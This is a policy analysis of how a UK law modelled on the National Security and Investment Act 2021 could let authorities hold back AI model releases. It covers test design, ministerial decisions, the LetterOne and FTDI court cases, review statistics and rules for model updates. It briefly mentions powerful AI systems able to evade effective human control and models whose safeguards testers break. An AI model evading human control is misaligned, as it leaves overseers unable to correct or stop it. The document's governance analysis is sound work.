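The main practical advantage of a national security test is access to secret information. Officials judging whether a model would help a hostile state need to know what that state can already do, and the intelligence agencies know more about this than a product regulator would. Developers may also be more willing to share details of a model's dangerous abilities with people who have security clearance.

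A security test should also be quicker than a general one, because reviewers could concentrate on a few severe dangers and would not have to decide whether a model treats job applicants fairly or gives poor financial advice. The time saved matters because each extra question can add weeks, and models may be out of date within months.

There are also political reasons to use a national security test. Parliament has already accepted a compulsory wait on security grounds, and the human rights committee itself credits the government with important steps on AI risks, "especially around national security". An American administration might tolerate a British security review more readily than a wider one because its own agencies also review models.

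A security test should also keep the power narrow. The UK government's *Foreword to the statement for the purposes of section 3* says the Act was meant always to default to openness. If the power to hold back AI models carried the same presumption, most releases would go ahead without interference.

That last advantage depends on ministers' restraint, because "national security" is undefined and they could interpret it more broadly over time. The 2024 statement already mentions technological capabilities and dependency. Suppose a foreign model is safe, cheap and much better than its rivals, and most British hospitals and water companies plan to adopt it. A minister could say that relying on one foreign supplier is a security risk. That might be true, but a minister who wanted to give a British competitor six more months to catch up could make the same argument.

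BEIS promised in 2018 that ministers would not use the Act to limit any particular country's access to the British market. A law on holding back AI models could turn that promise into a statutory rule by barring reviewers from considering trade or industrial benefits. But courts give ministers considerable latitude on security, so the rule would work best if reviewers had to record the specific danger they had found.

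Secrecy makes such abuse harder to spot, and it can do harm even when everyone is acting honestly. If reviewers find that a common safeguard fails, officials may classify the finding, even though other developers and their customers would benefit from knowing it. Some details should stay secret because they would help attackers. But AISI published its Zero Energy results along with the test's main limitations, so a regulator could probably disclose more than the Act requires of ministers.

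### A test of serious harm

The human rights committee proposes a much broader law, an AI Bill that would sort systems by risk. Systems that plan a social event or do the shopping would count as low risk, and their developers and users would face lighter duties. Systems "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights" would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

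This is a kind of hold, and it would cover the deepfakes and workplace surveillance that a security test misses. The committee would also ban some things outright, among them very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". Loss of control, which fits awkwardly under national security, is therefore near the centre of the committee's scheme.

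The ban goes further than a hold, since it would apply to development as well as release and would not end with a clearance. If developers had to prove that a very powerful model could not evade control, perhaps none of them could. AISI says there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

General-purpose models create a different problem for prior approval, because the same model can plan a party or screen job applicants. Reviewers would rate almost every frontier model high risk if they judged it by its most sensitive possible use, but almost none if they judged it by its ordinary use. The committee's answer is to give everyone in the supply chain duties according to their role. That makes sense for an employer using a hiring tool, but it does not settle whether a reviewer should allow the underlying model to be released.

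A narrower alternative would be a public-safety test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a think tank paper, suggests that if the government chose a narrow AI bill, the bill should deal with "cross-cutting public-safety risks posed by frontier AI". The paper does not propose holding back releases, but a drafter could build a test from its idea. Reviewers could ask, for instance, whether a release creates a real risk of many deaths or serious injuries, or of major disruption to essential services, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

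The three tests would treat some examples quite differently:

| What reviewers find | National security | Public safety, as worded above | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into hardened networks | Hold | Hold | Possibly hold |
| The model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| An agent may wipe hospital records by mistake | Arguable | Hold | Probably hold |
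| An image tool makes sexualised pictures of real people | Clear | Probably clear | Hold |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race | Clear | Clear | Hold |

The public-safety test fills the gap in the Act's risk factors because it does not require a hostile actor. Reviewers could still have security clearance and take advice from the intelligence agencies, and they would still look for only a few severe dangers. The test would also be harder to extend to trade concerns, since a minister would have to say who might die or which service might fail.

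A public-safety test would be vague too, though. Somebody would have to decide how many deaths count as "many", how likely they must be, and whether a huge financial loss counts at all. The complaint by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that nobody has defined acceptable risk would also apply to this test. A pure public-safety test could also allow the release of a model that helped a foreign state read diplomatic messages, because such espionage might never injure anyone or interrupt a service.

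Parliament could use both grounds, or keep national security and add that a threat need not come from a hostile person. Either option would cover most of the dangers that an order made after release would come too late to prevent. An image tool like Grok's would probably still launch without difficulty. To stop such a tool before release, Parliament would have to give reviewers the human rights committee's wider test and accept that reviewing every model would take longer.

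## Whether a minister should decide, and what the courts check

Whatever test Parliament chose for AI models, someone would have to apply it with incomplete evidence. Under the Act, a minister decides with advice from civil servants, and judges check whether the minister acted lawfully. Two court cases, brought by the investment group LetterOne and by the owner of the chip designer FTDI, show how this works.

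### How a case reaches the minister

Officials use some of the Act's powers in the minister's name. The High Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024) describes the review of LetterOne's ownership of Upp, a broadband company in the east of England. The Investment Security Unit's deputy director issued the call-in notice and its director made the interim order. The minister personally decides whether to make a final order.

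The unit prepares three papers for that decision:

- The risk assessment explains the danger. The department responsible for the industry adds an economic assessment, and the Foreign Office adds a diplomatic one.
- The remedies assessment compares possible remedies by how well they would work, how easy they would be to enforce, and what they would cost the government and the parties.
- The representations assessment summarises what the parties have said.

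If officials disagree about the risk or the remedy, the papers must tell the minister so.

The unit relies on other parts of government for technical knowledge. In the Upp case, the government accepted that the unit had no expertise in how the owners of a broadband company could exploit its network. The National Cyber Security Centre supplied that expertise. Two of its telecoms specialists, with 40 years' experience between them, concluded that the alternatives to a sale would not reduce the risk "in any meaningful way". Three other cabinet ministers also wrote to the business secretary before he decided.

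AISI could take the cyber centre's role in a review of an AI model. The minister would need a team like the unit to combine AISI's test results with advice from the intelligence agencies and the Foreign Office.

### What the parties learn, and when

Upp's call-in notice did little more than repeat the words of the Act. Five months later, a letter explained that the risk came from LetterOne's owners and listed possible remedies, including a forced sale. LetterOne made three sets of written representations and had two video meetings with officials. It also asked to meet the minister, but officials refused because a meeting might compromise his role as a "quasi-judicial decision-maker".

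LetterOne saw none of the three assessments until it went to court, and then it received only gists, which are summaries that leave out secret material. The government at first laid out the gists to look like the complete documents. A judge criticised this, and the government corrected it.

FTDI's owner had a similar complaint. When officials raised the risk to critical infrastructure, they referred the owner to a web page listing 13 broad sectors. The owner replied that it could not find any British infrastructure that relied on FTDI's products, and asked the government to be more specific.

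Vague reasons would do more damage in a review of an AI model than in the Upp case. The government was concerned about who owned Upp, and Upp could not change that. An AI developer can often repair a safeguard, but only if someone explains how it failed.

### The independent report that the Act removed

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority reported to the minister before the minister ruled on a merger. Its first report covered competition and summarised what others had said about security. If the minister ordered a full investigation, an independent group at the authority advised whether the merger was against the public interest and what to do about it. The minister had to accept the authority's findings on competition but had the final say on security.

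The 2021 Act removed the Competition and Markets Authority from security reviews. This cut a stage from the process and meant fewer people saw secret information. It also made sense because the authority's staff are experts in competition and relied heavily on the Ministry of Defence and other departments for security expertise.

But under the old system, someone other than the minister wrote a public report, and a minister who rejected its advice had to do so openly. The authority also shows parties its provisional views and invites comments. LetterOne argued that it should have received something similar, but the High Court held that the government could choose its own procedure as long as it was fair.

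The lost step would suit AI models better than it suited takeovers, because AISI has expertise in the main question. Parliament could require AISI to publish its findings on a model before the minister decided, leaving out details that would help attackers. The developer could then correct mistakes, and the public could see whether the minister had followed the evidence.

### Going to court

Section 49 of the Act sets the rules for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A claimant has 28 days to file, unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. LetterOne and FTDI's owner both filed on the 28th day after their final orders.

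The judge checks whether the minister had the power to make the order, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision, but does not decide afresh whether the deal is dangerous. If the order interferes with a human right, such as the right to property, the judge must also decide whether it is proportionate.

Some of the evidence is usually secret. With the court's permission, the government can present it in a closed hearing, which the claimant and its lawyers cannot attend. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the claimant's interests there. They can challenge the evidence but generally can't discuss it with the claimant, who may be the only one able to spot a mistake in it. The court then writes an open judgment and a closed one.

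### LetterOne and the sale of Upp

LetterOne's founders and ultimate owners were five Russian nationals. In December 2020, before LetterOne entered the British broadband market, a senior official told it that she "could not imagine" the minister calling in the investment. The next month LetterOne bought a dormant company for £100, renamed it Upp, and went on to invest £143.7 million.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain imposed sanctions on four of LetterOne's founders. The minister called in the purchase of Upp that May and ordered LetterOne to sell it in December. He concluded that the Russian state could pressure the owners, which might lead to espionage or disruption of the network. Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in September 2023 for less than LetterOne had invested.

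LetterOne accepted that there was a security risk but argued that a forced sale went too far. It was willing to accept outside audits and limits on its access to Upp's information, sites and staff. It also argued that the procedure was unfair, that the minister had overlooked other laws he could have used, and that the government should have compensated it in full.

The High Court rejected every ground of challenge in November 2024. The judge accepted the government's reasoning that the network might last up to three decades, during which sanctions could end and the founders could regain control. The official's reassurance in 2020 could not bind a minister after the invasion changed the situation.

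LetterOne could appeal only on compensation. The Court of Appeal dismissed its case in *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The judges saw some force in its criticisms of the High Court's reasoning but agreed with the result. LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market, chosen the buyer subject to the minister's approval, and kept the money. Parliament could have included a right to compensation in the Act, but had given ministers only an option to provide financial help.

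The case then went to the UK Supreme Court, whose public summary of the appeal, *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026), gives the hearing date as 10 November 2026. The question is whether the state can take property in the public interest without ensuring that the owner receives its market value, when paying it would not undermine the policy. The court has yet to rule. A win for LetterOne could lead to compensation but would not reverse the sale.

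Even that result might not help an AI developer much. A developer waiting for clearance still owns its model, and the law treats limiting the use of property more leniently than taking it away. The Court of Appeal noted that such limits do not normally require compensation, even when they cause serious financial loss. An order to destroy a model's weights would be closer to taking the property away.

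### FTDI and the missing reasons

FTDI Holding challenged the order to sell its stake on six grounds, including that the minister had acted too late, treated it unfairly and failed to give proper reasons. In January 2025 it asked the court for interim relief, meaning protection from the order until the case was over. The court refused the application, which was the first of its kind under the Act, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025).

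In *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), two High Court judges let the company's lawyers cross-examine two civil servants, which is rare in judicial review. But they found that the company had known enough about the alleged risk to respond to it, and that the order to sell was proportionate.

The company did win its argument that the final order gave inadequate reasons. The minister can leave secret reasons out of the copy of a final order that the parties receive, but not out of the original. FTDI's order did little more than name the risks and repeat the legal test, and the court called the relevant paragraphs "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive".

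The order still stood. An email and the papers given to the minister showed that he had proper reasons, and the court concluded that Parliament did not intend that every failure to state reasons would invalidate an order. There appears to have been no appeal.

The ruling gives ministers little incentive to explain their decisions. A law on AI models could make an order lapse unless the minister gave adequate reasons within, say, five working days.

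### How far the judges deferred

In the LetterOne case, the High Court gave three reasons to respect the minister's judgement. Parliament had given the decision to the minister. The minister could draw on expertise from across government that a court lacks. And because mistakes about security can have grave consequences, the decision should belong to someone voters can remove.

The judges deferred to the minister on whether there was a risk and how to deal with it. They had to reach their own view on proportionality, but they gave the minister's view great weight. The judge in LetterOne called the difference between this approach and asking only whether the minister had been rational "conceptually sound but in practice small", and the FTDI judges agreed.

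The courts were less deferential about what the Act means. They rejected the government's reading of the six-month limit on call-ins and its claim that the FTDI order contained adequate reasons, but neither finding changed the result.

A developer could therefore expect a court to check that the minister had followed the rules, but not to repeat AISI's tests or choose between rival experts. A judgment could also take so long that a frontier model would be well behind its competitors by the time it came. The FTDI case took nearly eight months from claim to judgment, even though the court had expedited it, and LetterOne waited 22 months for its first judgment. For most developers the useful remedy would be interim relief, but a court would probably be reluctant to grant it if that meant allowing the release of a model the minister considered dangerous.

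### The case for a minister

Ministers can see intelligence and ask the agencies what a hostile state would gain from a model. They also answer to Parliament, so if a model the minister had cleared helped someone shut down a hospital, MPs could demand an explanation and perhaps a resignation.

A minister can also weigh how a decision would affect Britain's relations with other countries. In the Upp case, the Foreign Office advised that the diplomatic risk would be low if LetterOne had to sell, and medium to high otherwise. Another paper warned that allies might think a milder remedy too soft. LetterOne argued that such advice was irrelevant, but the High Court found no sign that the minister had made the order for diplomatic reasons. Under the Act, therefore, a minister can consider diplomacy but can't use it to justify an order that security does not require.

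Diplomacy would matter more for AI models, because most of the developers are foreign. When AISI's access was disputed in September, ministers could raise the matter with Washington. An independent regulator would have had much less to offer in return.

### What Parliament can see

Parliament can only hold ministers to account for decisions it knows about. The Act requires an annual report to both Houses, which gives figures on notifications, call-ins and orders and the sectors they concern. Ministers must also publish a notice of each final order and tell the Commons when financial help reaches £100 million. The business secretary also wrote to the chair of the business select committee on the day of the Upp order.

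None of this lets Parliament judge whether a particular decision was right. The annual figures show how many deals ministers blocked, but not whether the evidence was good. Deals that ministers clear after a full review get even less attention, although a mistaken clearance could be more dangerous than a mistaken block.

Select committees can question ministers in public. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a July hearing at which three ministers gave evidence about AI. But ministers cannot discuss intelligence in a public session. While the Bill was in Parliament, peers tried to give a formal role to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who routinely see secret material. MPs rejected the change, and the government said the business committee should oversee the regime. The government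 and the business committee have since signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing sensitive information, so the committee's access depends partly on an agreement with the government it is checking.

For AI models, Parliament could write that access into the law. A few security-cleared members could see the evidence behind every refusal and a sample of clearances, perhaps after each decision to avoid delaying it.

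### The case against a minister

A minister who wants investment may find it hard to block the investor. Before LetterOne bought Upp, its chief executive wrote to the business secretary to promote the plan. The investment minister replied that the government "warmly welcomes LetterOne's continued confidence in the UK". The High Court rightly gave the reply no weight, and it did not stop a later minister from ordering the sale. But the same department was then responsible for both attracting and screening investment. The screening unit has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which reduces that conflict.

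AI would put a minister under stronger pressure. Before a decision, a developer could privately repeat the business secretary's own warning about losing the best models, and add that it was choosing where to build a data centre. A foreign government could link clearance to a trade deal.

The state also has its own interests. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, partly to explore using their models in public services. A minister who was counting on a new model to cut hospital waiting lists would have a reason to clear it. If the state had invested in a British developer, a minister might have a reason to delay a foreign competitor's model. These interests could affect a close decision even if the minister was honest.

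Few ministers could tell whether a technical assessment was sound. In the Upp case, officials dismissed one of LetterOne's proposals partly because they misdescribed the purpose of a telecoms security law. The government admitted the mistake in court, and the judge found it made no material difference. A similar mistake about an AI model could matter more, for instance if a summary presented results from a model tested without its safeguards as if they described the public version.

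### A regulator separate from AISI

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a regulator separate from AISI. It credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. Developers may be more open with researchers who cannot punish them, and researchers may prefer testing models to preparing court cases.

Others would give AISI more power or independence. ControlAI proposes turning it into an independent regulator with enforcement powers. An earlier Labour government plan was more modest. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by the technology law society SCL, the government promised to give AISI a statutory basis and strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that ministers also intended to make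 AISI an arm's-length body, which would have given it more distance from ministers.

If the regulator and AISI were separate, they would compete for the same small group of experts. Reviews would take longer if the regulator repeated AISI's tests. If it relied on those tests instead, developers would still have a reason to keep their models from AISI, so separation would protect AISI's reputation for neutrality better than its access to models.

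The committee thinks the government should decide what risk is acceptable. That is compatible with an independent regulator if ministers set the limits in advance and the regulator applies them to each model. Ministers would decide, for example, how much help with a cyber attack is too much, and the regulator would decide whether a particular model gives that much.

### Three ways to divide the decision

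| Design | Who answers for the decision | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister decides on AISI's advice | The minister | Can weigh intelligence and diplomacy | Open to lobbying and trade pressure |
| Regulator decides | The regulator | Technical skill and consistency | Little influence over foreign governments |
| Regulator decides, but the minister can override it on security grounds | Whoever has the final say | Combines technical and security advice | Possible delay and blurred responsibility |

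The first design is closest to the Act and the quickest to set up. Under it, judges would defer to the minister as much as they do now. They would defer somewhat less to a regulator, because voters cannot remove its members, although judges would still respect its technical knowledge. A developer might therefore have a slightly better chance of overturning a regulator's decision than a minister's.

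The second design would handle routine cases best. If 40 models a year needed a first check, a cabinet minister would have no good reason to read all 40 files. But a regulator might struggle if the decisive evidence was secret, or if the American government had cleared a model and wanted Britain to do the same.

The third design could work well, but much depends on which of the regulator's decisions the minister can override. If the minister could release a model that the regulator had refused, developers would lobby the minister after every refusal. Limiting the minister to blocking models that the regulator had cleared would remove the reason for that lobbying. The minister could still act on secret intelligence, but could not set aside a safety finding to attract investment.

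A one-way override could also keep British defenders from getting a model they needed in an emergency, if the regulator had refused to clear it for general use. Parliament could allow for this by letting the minister approve access for named organisations for a limited time. The minister would have to give written reasons and immediately notify the security-cleared members of the committee.

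## How quick and selective reviews have been since 2022

A hold on AI models would be easier to accept if reviewers worked quickly and seldom intervened. The government's annual reports on the Act provide evidence on both points. The latest, published on 14 July 2026, covers April 2025 to March 2026.

### Four years of figures

The Investment Security Unit received 1,324 notifications in 2025–26, 16% more than the year before, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary, and 42 were applications to validate deals already completed. Officials finished screening 1,220 notifications during the year. They cleared 1,166 and called in 54, or 4.4%.

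The table sets these results beside those of the three previous years, using Macfarlanes' comparison and the government's own counts of notifications.

| Year to March | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 865 | 906 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Share of screened notifications called in | 7.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Un-notified deals called in | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| All call-ins | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
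| Withdrawals after call-in | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Final orders | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Notifications have risen by about half since the first full year, while the call-in rate has barely moved since 2023–24. The number of final orders has varied too much to show a trend. Ministers blocked or unwound five deals in the first full year and only two over the next three years.

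Law firms disagree about how many deals the government called in during 2025–26 that nobody had notified. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) defines these as un-notified deals that the government finds through market monitoring and believes meet the Act's legal tests. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) counts four, and several other firms count six. Six must be right, because White & Case also gives a total of 60 call-ins, and 54 of those followed a notification.

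Un-notified deals were unusually risky. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* traces three of the nine final orders to un-notified deals, two to applications for retrospective validation, three to mandatory notifications and one to a voluntary notification. More than half of the restricted deals had not been screened in advance. The year before, 11 of the 17 final orders followed mandatory notifications, so 2025-26 may have been unusual. Still, an AI regulator would need staff to look for un-notified releases, such as private access for a few customers.

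According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the government forecast in November 2020 that there would be 1,000 to 1,830 notifications and 70 to 95 call-ins a year. That forecast assumed a lower threshold for mandatory notification than Parliament eventually chose. Notifications are now within the forecast range, and ministers are calling in fewer deals than forecast.

### AI deals

AI was involved in 15% of call-ins in 2023–24, 21% in 2024–25 and 7% in 2025–26, according to Baker McKenzie. Those percentages work out to about six, 12 and four deals. None of the nine final orders in 2025–26 concerned AI.

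Cabinet Office figures for 2024–25 show that AI featured in 29% of the 35 final notifications, or about ten. Some final notifications only end a review after the parties withdraw, but AI was not among the four sectors most often involved in that year's five withdrawals, so most of the ten were probably clearances. At least one of the 17 final orders involved AI, because synthetic biology and transport were the only listed sectors without one.

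Baker McKenzie suggests that changes in call-ins by sector may be an early sign of changing government priorities. But a fall from 12 deals to four could easily be chance, and one deal can count towards several sectors. Buyers may also have filed fewer AI notifications in 2025–26; the law firms' summaries don't give the number. Later years will be harder to compare if ministers narrow the AI definition as planned.

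### How long buyers wait

The table gives median times in working days, including days when officials paused the review to wait for information. The figures for 2025–26 come from Clifford Chance and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

| Stage | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to acceptance, mandatory notifications | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Acceptance to call-in, mandatory notifications | 29 | 29 | 29 |
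| Call-in to final notification | 48 | 40 | 47 |
| Call-in to final order | 53 | 100 | 97 |
| Filing to final order, notified deals | 105 | 136 | 122 |

Officials have met the 30-day screening deadline every time in these three years. Acceptance, which has no deadline, took four days in 2022–23 and now takes 11, more than twice the unit's own target of five. The government blames the rising number of notifications and says it is taking steps to speed up acceptance. Nothing suggests that officials delay acceptance to protect their record of meeting the screening deadline. A law on AI models could prevent a similar slowdown by setting a deadline for acceptance too.

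A buyer whose deal raises no concerns can expect to wait up to 41 working days (11 + 30), or just over eight weeks, though many probably wait less. The 2024–25 report gives no average for deals that officials clear at screening; its 29-day figure covers only deals they call in.

Buyers wait much longer when the minister ends up restricting the deal, with a median of 122 working days, or more than 24 weeks. All 17 final orders in 2024–25 needed the 45-day extension, though only one needed a further extension by agreement.

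A median does not show how long the slowest cases took. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the longest time the unit had taken to accept a notification. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026) records that Baroness Anderson replied by referring to the 2024–25 annual report, which contains only averages.

The unit may also soon move from the Cabinet Office to the new business department, where Jonathan Reynolds would take the decisions, Norton Rose Fulbright reported in August. The firm expects little practical change, but the move would presumably put one department in charge of both attracting and screening investment again.

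### No fines for failing to notify

No one has yet paid a penalty for failing to notify a deal, according to White & Case. The government's annual reports on the Act for 2023–24 and 2024–25 also record no completed prosecutions. Officials did identify 34 offences of completing a deal without approval in 2023–24, 60 in 2024–25 and 42 potential offences in 2025–26, but they accepted assurances that the companies had taken steps to avoid a repeat.

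Leniency makes sense when a company has made an honest mistake, especially since its purchase is already void. In *It’s that time of the year again*, Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026) wonder how long it will be before the government punishes someone as a warning to others.

A hold on AI models could not be enforced so leniently. Without the Act's rule that notifiable deals completed without approval are void, it would rely heavily on fines, and developers would soon stop worrying about a fine of 5% of turnover if the first 136 offenders only had to make a promise.

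### What the figures leave out

*National Security and Investment Act 2021, Section 61* (2021) requires ministers to report mostly counts and processing times, not evidence that decisions were right. Ministers don't have to publish anything about an individual deal before making a final order, so outsiders can't check officials' decisions to clear 1,166 deals at screening in 2025–26.

The figures also can't show how many deals the Act has deterred. Suppose 20 hostile buyers want to acquire British companies and ministers block two of them. The annual report will show two prohibitions whether the Act deterred the other 18 or officials missed them.

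The Act may have deterred some buyers. Buyers linked to China featured in 41% of call-ins in 2023–24 and 30% in 2025–26, and Baker McKenzie thinks the Act may have made Chinese investors less keen on Britain. Macfarlanes suggests that the five prohibitions in the first full year may have put off riskier buyers. Both explanations are plausible, but these figures are not enough to test them.

Buyers may also change a deal before filing it. Macfarlanes advises parties to riskier deals to consider early what conditions the government might impose and whether to allow for them in the contract. Typical conditions include keeping certain capabilities in Britain and protecting sensitive information. If a buyer gives up access to a company's source code before filing, officials may clear the deal at screening. The Act would have reduced a risk, but the annual report would count the deal as needing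 no intervention.

Macfarlanes asks whether a low call-in rate means that officials pick out the few risky deals or that the law makes too many harmless buyers file. There is some evidence of needless filing. Britain receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany, according to Mitchell and colleagues. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the responsible minister said that internal reorganisations and the appointment of liquidators had proved "very unlikely to present risk". He planned to exempt liquidator appointments and some reorganisations, partly to give officials more time for riskier deals.

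But needless filing does not seem to explain the recent growth. Between 2023–24 and 2025–26, the number of notifications screened rose by 373 and the number called in rose by 17, or 4.6% of the additional notifications. This is almost the same as the overall call-in rate, which should have fallen if the additional notifications had been mostly needless. These figures are also consistent with officials calling in roughly the same share regardless of what is filed.

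A hold on AI models would face the same argument. If 95% of models passed, developers would call the hold pointless and ministers would call it proportionate. The authority could help settle this by publishing what its reviews changed, such as how many developers repaired a safeguard after testers broke it.

### Fewer reviews, but harder ones

An AI authority would have far fewer cases to review than the Investment Security Unit. The Centre for the Governance of AI counted 375 model releases over eight years, an average of 47 a year. The count includes minor updates but covers only four developers, and the current pace may be faster. Even so, the unit receives about 28 times as many notifications a year.

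Each review of a model release would be harder, though, partly because the buyer's identity greatly helps officials decide which deals to examine. Buyers linked to China accounted for only 2% of accepted notifications in 2025–26 but 30% of call-ins. They had about 25 notifications and 18 call-ins, some of which may have concerned un-notified deals. All other buyers together had about 1,200 notifications and 42 call-ins.

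Reviewers of AI models would lack that shortcut for a public launch, so they might need to call in half of all releases instead of 4.4%. At 47 releases a year, that would mean about 23 full reviews, well below the unit's 60. The authority could probably manage that number if it had enough skilled testers, but it could not clear nearly all releases after an initial look.

It is hard to say how long those tests would take, because AISI does not appear to publish a standard length for its pre-release testing. Some of the work is quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated network took less than six hours, and testers can run many attempts at once. Other work, such as studying whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory techniques, could take weeks because researchers have to recruit volunteers and watch them try. Testers also need time to build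 new tests when a model passes all the old ones.

Under the voluntary system, AISI has to fit its tests into the time left before launch. A statutory review would let the authority decide what it needed to know first. It would also remove some of the pressure to finish, which is one reason to keep a firm deadline.

### How far AI moves during a review

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

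If that rate continued, the best models would improve considerably while the authority reviewed one of them:

| Wait, from filing to decision | Working days | Months | Growth in the longest time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance at screening | 41 | 1.9 | 1.4 times |
| Full review, with no pauses or agreed extensions | 116 | 5.3 | 2.8 times |
| Median deal ending in a final order, 2025–26 | 122 | 5.6 | 2.9 times |

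Suppose a developer submits for review a model with a ten-hour time horizon, the longest in the world. After 116 working days, the best model elsewhere would have a time horizon of about 28 hours. The developer would be releasing an outdated model in Britain, and the review would have protected the public from capabilities that better models already had.

This is a strong argument against copying the Act's timetable, but a weaker one against reviewing models at all. If abilities nearly triple in five months, each new model differs more from anything testers have examined before, which is more reason to review it before launch. Time horizons also don't measure danger, so a model that can handle a 28-hour programming task is not necessarily 2.8 times as useful to a criminal as one that can handle a ten-hour task.

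Parliament could set the deadline for a review according to how much progress it was willing to miss. To keep growth in the longest time horizon below 25% during a review, the authority would have to decide within about 25 working days of filing, which is less than the Act allows for screening alone. That might be enough time if testers had access to the model well before the developer filed.

### Which updates would need a new filing

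If every change to a released model needed clearance, a developer that updated its model every two weeks would have four newer versions ready before the first got through a 41-day screening. But exempting all updates would let a developer clear a weak model and then update it into a dangerous one.

Requiring a new filing only for a material gain in a dangerous ability would avoid both problems, but some kinds of update need rules of their own:

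| Change | New filing? |
|---|---|
| A new model above the threshold | Yes |
| More training for a cleared model | If tests show a material gain in a dangerous ability |
| New tools, such as the ability to run code | If tests with those tools show such a gain |
| Weaker safeguards | Yes |
| Wider access, such as publishing the weights | Yes |
| Stronger safeguards or an urgent security repair | No, but the developer tells the authority afterwards |
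| A lower price or a friendlier tone | No |

Urgent repairs have to go out at once, because users would otherwise be stuck with a known weakness while officials read the form.

The authority should compare each update with the last version it cleared, not the last version the developer released. Suppose a gain of 10% on a hacking test triggers a new filing. Five updates of 9% each would improve the score by 54% in total without triggering a filing if the developer compared each one only with the version before. Buyers can't avoid the Act by splitting a purchase into smaller ones, because the thresholds apply to their whole stake.

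Developers would have to judge for themselves when an update needed a filing, and they would sometimes get it wrong. Buyers already make such mistakes under the Act, even though it gives them percentages and written sector definitions. According to the Cabinet Office, 12 of the 37 notifications that the government rejected in 2024–25 should have been mandatory notifications but were submitted as another type. "Material gain" is vaguer than "more than 25% of the shares", so developers would probably make more mistakes. The authority could reduce these mistakes by publishing standard tests and answering questions about borderline updates within a few days.
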